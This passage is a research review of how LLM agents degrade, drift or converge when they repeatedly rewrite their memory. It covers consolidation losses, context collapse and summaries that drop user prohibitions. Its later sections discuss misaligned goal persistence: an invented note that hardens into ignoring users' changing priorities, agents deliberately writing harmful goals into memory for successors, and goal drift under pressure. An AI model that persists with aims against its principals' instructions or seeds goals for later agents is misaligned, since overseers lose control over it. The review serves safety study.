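Developers usually tell the model to keep its memory faithful to the source, which should weaken the pull of an attractor. For one of the memories in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, the prompt required the model to preserve every name, number, date and list item verbatim and to add nothing. But it also set a word limit, normally 2% of the length of the sessions being summarized. The model can't follow both instructions for long, so it has to leave things out, and its own biases can influence what it omits.

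The length limit also causes losses unrelated to those expectations. If a summary was more than 10% over the limit, the model got one more attempt, and then a program cut off the end. This cut removed the line that had moved to the end of GPT-6 Luna's notes. Chain experiments without a length limit can't show this effect.

A company may also replace the model while keeping the memory, which amounts to changing F in the middle of a chain. The researchers did this at session 30 of 50, without changing the model that answered the questions. With a notebook memory, switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6 Luna raised the share of early facts that survived to session 50 by 21 percentage points compared with not switching. The reverse switch lowered it by 18 points. Switching had little effect on memories that kept raw or extracted entries.

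The newer model isn't always better at rewriting memory. With the variant that keeps only the latest session word for word, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts by session 50, while the newer Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. When Haiku 5.5 took over a memory from Haiku 4.5, the share of early facts that survived was 64 percentage points lower than without the switch. In most of the rewritten memories, the amount retained moved toward the new model's usual level, much as the end of a chain depends on which model does the rewriting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a memory built by GPT-5.4 became less useful when the much weaker GPT-5 nano kept updating it (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*).

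### When memory affects what the agent sees

In a rewriting chain, a text affects only the texts that follow it. An agent also uses its memory to decide what to do, and its actions affect what it sees next. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. An agent calls an online service, API X, and its requests time out several times. The agent records "API X failed". The service may only have been limiting requests temporarily, but the note doesn't mention that possibility. In later sessions the agent reads the note and avoids API X, so it never finds out that the service works.

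This error can persist without any rewriting, since the agent could read the same note every time. It also makes the outcome depend on the start, which is the opposite of what an attractor does. An agent that first called API X an hour later might have recorded that the service works and kept using it. Two copies of one model could then keep opposite notes about the same service indefinitely. The reverse error doesn't last, because an agent that has wrongly recorded that a service works will call it and discover the mistake.

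Liao and colleagues propose storing rival conclusions, each with its own confidence p. When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion, its confidence becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99. If p and Δ are both 0.7, the result is 0.91. Evidence for a rival conclusion lowers the confidence to 0.25. The formula treats each piece of evidence as independent, so several timeouts caused by one overload would count as several separate reasons to believe that the service had failed.

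The researchers tested the method on 102 badly wrong conclusions in a memory for ALFWorld, which they updated with a mixture of correct and misleading observations. The right conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often as in a memory that stored only one conclusion at a time. But because the researchers supplied the observations, the test doesn't show whether an agent would try API X again and get the correct evidence itself.

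### A simple model

The following model combines rewriting and evidence. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not fitted to data. Let m be a property of the memory on a scale from 0 to 1, such as how unusual a user's tastes are according to the notes. After each session,

m(t+1) = m + k(a − m) + g(e − m)

Here a is the attractor, the value toward which rewriting moves the memory, and e is the value the evidence supports. The rewriting pull k is the fraction of the distance to a that one rewrite would close. The evidence weight g is the fraction of the distance to e that one session of evidence would close.

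Suppose the model tends to describe everyone as an average user (a = 0), while the sessions show a very unusual one (e = 1). If k = 0.05 and g = 0.10, the memory stops changing when the two pulls cancel:

m = (ka + ge) / (k + g) = 0.10 / 0.15 ≈ 0.67

The notes then permanently describe the user as more average than the sessions suggest, even though evidence keeps arriving and has twice the weight of the rewriting. If the evidence stops, each session multiplies the distance from a by 0.95, so the distance halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 sessions.

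An agent that acts on its memory may also get some of its own beliefs back as evidence. For example, if it recommends only ordinary books because of its notes, the user can choose only ordinary books. If 80% of the evidence reflects the memory in this way, then e = 0.8m + 0.2. The agent still receives the same amount of apparent evidence, but the evidence term shrinks to 0.02(1 − m), and the memory settles at 0.02 / 0.07 ≈ 0.29.

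In the model, memories can also end up similar mainly because of the evidence, so similar endings are not enough to establish that rewriting caused them. With evidence, each session multiplies the influence of the starting memory by 0.85, so only 4% of an initial difference is left after 20 sessions, an attractor strength of 0.96 on the scale of Perez and colleagues. Without evidence, 36% would remain. Most of the pull comes from the evidence, and the memory ends closer to e than to a.

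Real memories won't follow the formula exactly. A name is either in the memory or missing, and a single update can delete most of a notebook. A fact that never comes up again has an evidence weight of zero after its first session, while a habit the user shows every day has a much higher one. The rewriting pull will also vary with the model, the instruction and the space available.

### Measuring drift

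Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a measure of drift as part of SSGM, a framework for controlling how agents change their memories. SSGM pairs a memory that the agent can rewrite with an append-only log, and periodically uses the log to correct the memory. Drift is

1 − similarity(E(memory), E(reference))

where E turns a text into an embedding and the reference is an ideal, accurate record. In practice, the log would stand in for that record.

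The paper includes a figure in which "I like mild spicy food" gradually becomes "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. The figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The proposed measure might miss this case, because changing "mild" to "very" can have little effect on the embedding of a long memory. An accurate short summary may also score as different from a long log. Because the measure compares a memory only with its own reference, it can't show whether several memories are becoming alike.

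Lam and colleagues expect drift in an uncontrolled memory to grow roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If so, correcting the memory every N updates would limit drift to about what N updates can cause, provided the correction works. If there is an attractor, drift should instead slow as the memory approaches it. The proposed measure of drift can't exceed 2, so even proportional growth would eventually have to stop. Slowing would therefore be better evidence of an attractor if it began long before that limit.

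### Five predictions

The chain experiments suggest five predictions about rewritten memories.

**Open-ended reflections will move further toward the model's habits than constrained records.** Perez and colleagues found a stronger pull when models were told to "continue" a text than when they were told to "rephrase" it. Researchers could test the prediction by giving two copies of an agent the same sessions, then asking one to reflect on what the user is like and the other to list the user's stated preferences. The prediction is wrong if, after the same number of rewrites, the reflections still depend on their starting text as much as the lists do.

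**Memories that start out different will become more alike if the same model keeps rewriting them.** In the Gemini chains about artificial sweeteners, texts that began with very different degrees of certainty all ended near the same level. A test in agents should use sessions that contain no evidence about the property being measured, since shared evidence would also make the memories more alike. The prediction fails if the memories differ as much after 50 rewrites as they did at the start.

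**Dates, hedges and sources will change or disappear before the main subject does.** When Gemini passed the library article along repeatedly, hedges and quotations typically vanished within a few steps, but the city's name always survived. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar change in an agent's memory, where a woman in the conversation hoped to establish a sports academy and the memory stated that she was already building one. Such changes became more common over repeated rewrites, though the set of memories also differed from round to round. It would be evidence against the prediction if dates and hedges lasted as long as names when none of them came up again.

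**A summary will return to its usual wording after a small edit.** Wang and colleagues' paraphrase chains mostly did so even when the team replaced words with synonyms at every step. To test this in a memory, researchers could reword one line without changing its meaning and let the model keep rewriting the summary. If the new wording remains through many full rewrites, the prediction is wrong. The prompt must require a fresh text each time, because a model allowed to leave acceptable sentences alone could keep the edited line.

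**False notes against using a tool will outlast false notes in favour of using one.** In Zeng's chains of work briefs, a planted false name survived about as well as the true one, so faithful copying alone doesn't remove errors. An agent can correct a false note if it finds evidence against it, and it is more likely to find that evidence when its notes lead it to try the tool. To test this, researchers could plant one note that a working tool is broken and another that a broken tool works. If agents drop both equally fast without outside help, the prediction fails. That might happen with an agent that routinely retests tools it believes are broken.

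## What happens when agents keep rewriting their memory?

When an agent keeps rewriting its memory, the memory usually becomes more useful at first and then less useful, sometimes until the agent would do better without it. Most of the evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied agents that turn solved problems into lessons for later ones. They use "consolidation" to mean replacing stored records with shorter, more general notes. A "raw episode" is an unedited record of a single task.

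Nearly all the tests measure how many tasks an agent completes with a given memory. A decline in that number isn't by itself evidence of an attractor, and neither is a falling accuracy score in a chain. Researchers have hardly studied whether the texts become alike.

### Puzzles the model had already solved

The clearest experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. Each puzzle combined a way of choosing objects, such as "the largest" or "everything inside a frame", with a change to make to them, such as recolouring or shifting. There were six ways of choosing, which the researchers call families. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered each puzzle by writing a short program.

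Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They showed it the correct solutions one at a time, had it update its memory after each, and then repeated the process with the same puzzles. After ten rounds, the model solved only about 54% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the body and the figure show it is the share it solved.) When the model wrote its memory from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved all or nearly all of the puzzles.

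The gap was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with the memory written in one pass and 55.8% with the memory updated puzzle by puzzle. They also tested every puzzle that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, 33 in all:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
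| After 1 round | 55.1% | 22 |
| After 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

These results suggest that the fall from 100% overstates the damage. If GPT-5.4 could solve the original 19 puzzles every time, all of them would be among the 33, and the average without memory would be at least 79% (19 puzzles at 100% and 14 at 50%). The actual average was 58.5%, so the model had probably solved some of the 19 by luck. The fall from 55.1% after one round to 38.5% after ten is better evidence of damage, because the choice of puzzles can't explain it.

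The average also obscures how much GPT-5.4's results differed between puzzles after a single round. GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs, whereas a model that solves a puzzle half the time has about one chance in 1,000 of failing it ten times in a row. To average 55.1% overall, GPT-5.4 must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory apparently made some puzzles much easier and others almost impossible.

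### Other tasks and stronger models

The same rise and fall appeared in other kinds of task. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent's success rate was 0.64 with a memory of shopping routines built from eight examples, but 0.20 with one built from 128, the same as with no memory. Raw records of the same shopping trips stayed useful as their number grew. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 memory updates and then declined until the test ended at 100 updates.

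Zhang and colleagues also gave four stronger models full control of their own memory. Each ran as a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete whatever it had stored. The researchers tested it on 50 puzzles at several points over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
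| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its score without memory. We would expect some of this pattern by chance, because the best of several noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one, and the final score will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed. GPT-5.5's initial improvement was only one puzzle out of 50. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the declines of GLM and DeepSeek, which were 11 puzzles each.

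The researchers then tested seven published memory systems with two models. Every system declined from its peak in at least one setting, though a few combinations hardly declined.

Part of the problem seems to be that the model relies too heavily on its memory. When a program searched for a better prompt to use with a damaged memory, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt it found told the model to treat remembered strategies as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning. The length of the prompt doesn't seem to be the cause, since padding it with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points.

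### How the lessons go wrong

One of the three causes Zhang and colleagues found is wrong grouping. A model has to recognise which puzzles belong together before it can write a good lesson about them. A model that had to consolidate at every step often combined puzzles from different families. For example, one lesson about objects inside a frame also included an instruction to look for a matching shape outside the frame and copy its colour into the centre of the object inside, though no puzzle in the set worked that way. A model that could keep raw episodes stored examples of all six families, but only after 71 steps and 568 examples.

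Lessons can also lose the conditions under which they apply. The researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite its memory 50 times while showing it the same puzzle, whose rule was to recolour the largest object. After the first rewrite, the lesson still included "max size" as an example of what to measure. After the fiftieth, it included only "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which is too vague for the solver to know what to look for. In ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, lessons about moving an object misled agents when they had to clean the object first.

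The third cause is overfitting, where a lesson fits the examples too closely. When the model saw puzzles from only one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

After ten rounds with the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4's memory contained one lesson: find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle that required erasing all objects of one colour. Its program passed all ten tests when the model had no memory, but when the lesson was in the prompt, the program looked for a frame, produced an empty grid and passed none.

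Chain experiments had suggested that a text's main subject would outlast its details, and the lessons partly fit that prediction. In another run, GPT-5.4 repeatedly merged new puzzles into a lesson about frames. The steps for finding the frame and erasing everything outside it survived with little change, but the instruction for the remaining objects changed from flipping them to recolouring them and then to shifting them. These changes may reflect the latest puzzles rather than a habit of the model. The single lesson left from the 19 puzzles doesn't fit the prediction as well, because whole subjects had disappeared along with their details.

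Changes in detail can have large effects. Liu and Zhao found that dates and degrees of certainty drifted in rewritten memories. They also gave three models either a correct or a distorted memory, and the distorted memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points.

### Losing almost everything in one step

A memory can also collapse suddenly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its whole memory after every task in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. At step 60, the memory had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the agent shortened the memory to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no memory.

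The long memory had therefore added only three percentage points, and the short one was worse than having no memory. If that second difference isn't chance, the remaining 122 tokens were misleading as well as incomplete. The paper calls this context collapse and describes it as a general risk of having a model rewrite its whole memory at once, but gives figures for only this case.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in ALFWorld. In a single update, GPT-5-nano merged 50 notes totalling 48,506 characters into one note of 1,960 characters, meant to cover every kind of household task. The strongest of the three models that used the memory then completed 24 of 48 tasks instead of 37, still more than the 19 it completed without memory. At the next update the memory had two notes and was growing again, so the single note was not a fixed point.

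The sudden losses in these memories look more like the occasional large errors that Laban and colleagues found when models repeatedly edited documents than like a steady pull toward short, general text. A steady pull would have shrunk the memories gradually.

*Agentic Context Engineering* proposes solving this with small edits. The memory is a list of items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. The model attempts a task, draws lessons from the result and proposes new items. An ordinary program then adds them to the list and removes near-duplicates, so the language model never rewrites the whole memory. On agent tasks, this method beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6%.

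But small edits don't guarantee that a memory stays useful. Zhang and colleagues tested this method among seven systems, and it had the largest decline in their AppWorld results. It ended 50 percentage points below its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5. Storing lessons as separate items protects old ones from being erased together in one update, but the model can still add bad ones.

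### Keeping the raw episodes

To find out which part of an update does the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what it could see or do when it updated its memory:

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing old ones | 70.0% |
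| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Accuracy without memory was 38.6%. Accuracy was 20.8 points higher when the model could only add or delete lessons than when it could also edit them in place. This comparison is the most informative because nothing else differed. It suggests that rewriting is more harmful than deleting, though the three restricted versions apparently ran only once each, and scores for the unrestricted version varied by several points from run to run.

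Hiding the old lessons helped when the model updated its memory after every puzzle, presumably because earlier mistakes could no longer influence new lessons. When it updated after every eight puzzles, hiding them lowered accuracy slightly. Even the best version with lessons did worse than keeping the raw solutions, so the model was already losing some information when it first wrote a lesson.

In another comparison, the agent could choose at each step whether to keep a raw episode, delete an entry or consolidate episodes into lessons. It quickly filled the space for raw episodes and wrote few lessons. Zhang and colleagues report that it was about twice as accurate as an agent that had to consolidate everything. Nearly all the improvement came from the raw episodes. When the agent could read only its lessons, it did no better than with no memory, and an agent that couldn't consolidate did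 at least as well as one that could choose.

Making consolidation optional does not reliably help by itself. In ten repeated runs, optional consolidation scored 49.0% and forced consolidation 43.2% when the model updated after every puzzle. With eight puzzles per update, optional consolidation scored 39.8% and forced consolidation 47.8%. Delaying the update helped more. Forced consolidation scored 59.0% when the model waited for 32 puzzles, which gave it more examples to compare and meant fewer rewrites.

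Keeping records also worked well in ALFWorld. Over four repeats, GPT-5.4-mini completed 91% of tasks with a log of earlier attempts, between 57% and 75% with three systems that write lessons, and 52% without memory. But in AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with the small-edits method and at most 70% with any version of the log.

A model had summarised each attempt in these logs once, so the entries weren't completely raw. But no model later rewrote them or merged them into general lessons, as happened with the consolidated memories. One careful summary may therefore do little harm, even if a hundred successive rewrites do a lot.

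A log can't grow forever if the agent has to read all of it. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini put its whole memory into every prompt during a run of 5,000 crafting tasks. Its success rate was only 4% to 8%, and it dropped to zero when the memory outgrew the model's input limit of 272,000 tokens. Three size-limited memories didn't fail this way, though each run used only one order of tasks and could have missed a gradual decline.

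A practical compromise is to let the agent rewrite its notes but not the records behind them. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes such a system, which keeps an unchanged history of what the agent saw. In one case, the agent used visual details from that history to correct an earlier interpretation, which it could not have done from its written description alone.

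### When rewriting helps

Nightly rewriting helped the agent in *Can an LLM dream?*, which seems to contradict all this. Rewriting raised its scores on multi-session questions from 0% to 71%. On all answerable questions, the agent scored 76% with rewriting and 14% without it after ten simulated days of conversation.

The difference depends largely on what the agent did instead of rewriting. Each day brought about 130,000 tokens of conversation, and the memory could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth. Without rewriting, the agent kept only the most recent messages that fit, so it had discarded most of what the questions asked about. Zhang and colleagues instead compared rewriting with keeping every episode. Rewriting can be better than forgetting most of the past and still be worse than keeping all of it.

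The study is still evidence that rewriting a memory doesn't have to degrade it. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, remembered facts from ten nights earlier about as well as facts from the night before. But it edited separate items and didn't have to replace the whole text. The questions were also about specific facts, such as what a user had said, rather than general lessons, which could lose the conditions under which they apply. Ten nights is also a short run compared with the hundreds of updates in the other experiments.

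During the nightly rewrite, the agent recognised passages from *Moby-Dick* as out of place and left them out, but it sometimes stored plausible errors as fact. When the researcher changed 40% of the messages before each rewrite, for instance by swapping one detail for another, recall fell to 60%. On questions where at least one correct copy of the answer remained alongside altered ones, the agent answered only 40% correctly.

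To test memories shared between models, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, rewrote 176 invented memories once to remove ambiguity and had three different models answer questions from each version. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' factual agreement was 0.730 with the original memories and 0.735 with the fully rewritten ones, so a single rewrite made no detectable difference to agreement. Drift could still have occurred, since the models disagreed with each other a good deal whichever version they used, and the researchers estimated that the test could detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. The test also didn't cover repeated rewriting.

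A memory can also improve with use when only its organisation changes. In *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent update its memory after each question by adding, strengthening or weakening links between memories, without changing their text. The full system answered 76% of questions on one standard memory test, compared with 69% for the best alternative, and the researchers found that the link adjustments consistently contributed to its performance. This step isn't a transmission chain, because no text passes through the model and back into storage.

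Some agents also rewrite individual entries too rarely for a long chain to form. In two of the settings in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), agents revised at most four memories more than once. In another, they revised 47 memories more than once, but none more than seven times. Predictions from chains of 50 or 100 steps are of limited use for entries like these.

### Do different memories become alike?

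None of these studies started agents with deliberately different memories, gave them the same experiences and compared the texts at the end. The closest measurement is by Gupta and colleagues, who analysed 805 saved memories from 13 memory systems to see whether entries become more similar before an agent's accuracy declines. For a memory with n entries, they calculated

ρ = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of entries

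where eᵢ is the embedding of entry i and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. Their main analysis found no reliable warning sign. In a second analysis, which looked for changes before the first checkpoint after peak accuracy, entries moved closer to their nearest neighbours about 50 updates in advance. But the number of entries changed just as early, and the overall similarity ρ gave no advance warning.

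Even a clear rise in ρ would not have shown that different memories converge. If one memory consists of 40 near-identical notes about lamps and another of 40 near-identical notes about frames, both have a ρ close to 1 but share nothing. Researchers would have to measure similarity between memories as well as within them.

The ALFWorld experiments include one sign that the act of rewriting can pull a memory toward particular content. GPT-5-nano updated a memory 200 times, each time with one example of each of six kinds of task. After 20 updates, the memory held 42 notes on clearly different points. After 200, it held 38 notes, and 21 of them opened with nearly the same advice to light up objects with a desk lamp, although only one of the six kinds of task, and so a sixth of the examples, needs the lamp. With this memory, the strongest solver completed 22 of 48 tasks, down from 41 with the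 memory GPT-5-nano started from.

This looks like the repetition in conversations between copies of a model, but it comes from a single run with a single starting memory. When the researchers used the same models and fed in one kind of task at a time, the memory collapsed into the general note about household tasks instead. GPT-5.4's puzzle memories also ended in different places. Ten rounds with the 19 puzzles left one lesson about frames, while a run through 250 puzzles left two lessons about choosing the most common shape. Both memories had become narrow, but on different subjects. The two runs used different sequences of puzzles, so this isn't strong evidence against an attractor, but it does show that a shrinking memory doesn't always shrink to the same content.

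The ten repeated runs with 33 puzzles are evidence for the opposite. If each run built its own memory, as the description suggests, then the agent failed the same 11 puzzles with all ten memories after one round. If each memory had caused failures on a random third of the puzzles, the chance of a given puzzle failing in all ten runs would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. The memories must therefore have had similar weaknesses. But they all started empty and were built from the same solutions, so this can't show that memories with different starting points would become alike.

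*Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) gives a small example of memories that stayed different between runs. At week 40 of a simulated community, the same character's notes emphasised guilt about family in one run, avoidance through writing in another, and conversations that led to a promised visit in the third. The character's experiences also differed between runs, which may fully explain the differences in the notes.

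*Agentic Context Engineering* cites a more suggestive case from outside agent memory. Programs that repeatedly improve a prompt for writing software tests kept arriving at nearly the same generic instruction, to create tests that "ensure methods behave as expected". But all the prompts were for the same task, so some similarity was likely from the start.

The other predictions from chains are also largely untested. No one seems to have compared open-ended reflections with strict lists over the same sessions, or changed the wording of one note to see whether it returns to its earlier form. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* does contain an example of stable wording, in the line about a user's favourite shops that GPT-6 Luna eventually dropped from its notes because of the length limit. The model rewrote the summary after every session, but between sessions 8 and 30 the line kept all its brand names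 and changed by only a few words.

No one has compared false notes that discourage using a tool with false notes that encourage it, either. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents can create false lessons from failure. When GPT-5.4 updated its memory from both successful and failed attempts, two of its five final lessons described the same rule for shifting parts of a shape, but no puzzle had used that rule. It apparently came from a recurring mistake in the model's failed programs.

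## Could rewriting keep, erase or create a long-term goal?

In principle, rewriting could keep, erase or create a long-term goal, but apparently no study has followed a goal through many rewrites of an agent's memory. The closest experiments suggest that a task tends to outlast the limits on how to do it, and that a few stored sentences can change what an agent does.

The concern is that an agent could write down a goal that extends beyond its current task, then read it in the next session, act on it and restate it in the updated notes. The goal would then last as long as the notes do, even though the model's weights never change. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* uses the term "memetic spread" for the general process, in which long-term memory makes an initially rare disposition more common or more potent.

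A small calculation gives the condition for this. Let p be the chance that a session writes the aim into notes that lack it, and q the chance that a session drops it from notes that contain it. In the long run, the share of sessions that end with the aim in memory is

share = p / (p + q)

Suppose p is 0.001, so without memory the aim would appear in one session in 1,000. If memory carries the aim forward and each session has a 10% chance of losing it, the share of sessions with the aim rises to 1%. With a 1% chance of loss, the share is 9%, and with a 0.1% chance, it is half. A rare aim therefore becomes common only if the chance of losing it during rewriting is about as low as the chance of it appearing without memory.

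### One note, three histories

Suppose an agent spends several weeks moving a company's customer records to a new database. The notes below are invented, not model output. They show three things that could happen to the instruction "Finish the migration even if priorities change" over 20 rewrites.

| Rewrite | The aim wears away | The aim survives | An aim emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Finish the migration even if priorities change | Finish the migration even if priorities change | Migration 60% done. Two sessions ended before the tests ran |
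| 1 | Finish the migration, and check with the team if priorities change | Keep the migration moving even if priorities change | The migration stalled twice when other work came up |
| 5 | Migration ongoing. Follow the team's current priorities | The migration is the main priority, whatever else comes up | Interruptions are the main risk to the migration |
| 20 | Follow the team's current priorities | See the migration through regardless of other requests | Finish the migration even if priorities change |

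The aim should gradually fade if it is far from what the model would otherwise write and nothing in the new sessions supports it. For example, an assistant trained to follow its users will seldom write, unprompted, that it plans to ignore their new priorities, so each rewrite might slightly soften a note that states such a plan.

An aim that is close to the model's usual text should survive, and the agent's own behaviour can strengthen it. If the note makes the agent work on the migration every day, every session log will record that work, which gives the agent some reason to call the migration the main priority when it next rewrites the note. This is the same feedback as in the book-recommendation example.

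An aim that nobody wrote can emerge only if each rewrite shifts the text in the same direction. In the invented example, a record becomes an explanation, then a risk, then a rule, and each step looks like a reasonable reading of the one before. According to iterated learning theory, this shift grows beyond the model's original bias only if the model favours the most probable reading at each step, or if its actions supply new support for the aim.

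Rewriting may also keep one half of the note and lose the other. "Finish the migration" is an ordinary task, while "even if priorities change" is the worrying part. Chains often lose qualifications early, and losing this one would make the note harmless. But dropping the qualification from "Finish the migration unless the client cancels it" would make the goal more persistent, even if no rewrite added a word.

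### Polite aims

Toxicity fell close to zero in the telephone-game chains, but that gives no reason to expect rewriting to remove a harmful goal that is politely worded, such as "See the migration through regardless of other requests."

Agents can converge in style without converging in action. Grok's replies for and against a proposal converged in style but not in stance. Similarly, two agents could keep notes in the same calm, professional tone that contain opposite instructions. But a change of tone can itself matter. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be.

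### Stored text changes what agents do

An aim in memory matters only if the agent acts on it. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether irrelevant notes affect an agent's actions. They built 105 scenarios in which an agent had to choose software settings for a professional task. In one, it had to decide how thoroughly to check a product catalogue before a large merge. The agent's memory held either neutral facts about the user or personal habits that all showed the same tendency, such as skimming novels quickly.

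The researchers measured the share of critical settings that changed from the value the model chose without memory to a worse one. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that share was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with the one-sided ones.

These are worst cases, because the researchers had a model revise each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, and kept the strongest version. Shared vocabulary also contributed to the effect, for example when a memory mentioned being "quick" and a setting was called "quick". After the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove such overlaps, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%.

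The experiment tests how agents read a memory, not what happens when they rewrite it repeatedly. In one part, though, the agents learned the habits through conversation and three widely used memory systems selected what to store, which amounts to a single rewrite. The systems often dropped the personal context and stored the habit as a general instruction, and the agents still chose bad settings much more often than with neutral memories. A single rewrite can therefore turn a remark about reading novels into a rule about work, without anyone intending it.

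*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studies the case where an agent can't yet achieve a harmful goal, so it deliberately writes the goal into memory for a later agent to act on.

### Goals in one long session

Researchers use "goal drift" for an agent's departure from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails then argued for the other goal. The main measure was

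drift = share invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

with negative values counted as 0. An agent that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. When the prompt simply stated profit as the goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful prompt, which called profit the "one and only goal", reduced drift in every model.

The agents did worse when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though it didn't sell quite all of its old stocks in the hardest runs.

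To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction doesn't explain it. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of replies they replaced. They concluded that agents tend to imitate their own record. The evidence is only suggestive, because an agent that copies gibberish can't buy stocks, and so gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal.

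*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025. Under the same kind of pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models returned to the assigned goal.

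Another of their tests gave an agent a new instruction that conflicted with its own record. The agent sought profits for 15 steps. The researchers then changed its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its input) to tell it to lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept seeking profits. News and emails were also pushing the agents toward profit at that point, so the record may not have been the only reason.

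In all these experiments the agent worked within one conversation and never rewrote a memory. If agents drift because they imitate their past actions, summarising might reduce the drift, since a summary replaces dozens of examples with a few sentences. Keeping the goal would then depend on whether those sentences state it correctly.

### What repeated summaries keep

When a coding agent's record grows too long, the agent usually writes a summary, discards the record and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Like a rewritten memory, each summary builds on the previous one.

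Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked whether such chains of summaries kept three rules. The agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, without using the internet and with an original design. These rules were in the first message, so the agents continued to see them only if the summaries repeated them. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, the average number of rules missing was 0.92 in the first summary, 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth.

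Part of this rise may reflect which models wrote the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. With the tightest length limit, Codex wrote about 28 summaries per run and Opus about five, so the late summaries came disproportionately from the model that dropped the most rules.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions and checked which of the users' instructions survived the next summary. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can tell what it is building from the unfinished program, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

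By the formula for a rare aim, an aim that arises once in 1,000 sessions would be present in 1.6% of sessions if each rewrite had a 6% chance of losing it, and in only 0.3% if that chance were 37%. These figures probably understate the long-run share of sessions with the aim, because a statement that survives one summary is likely to be more durable than average.

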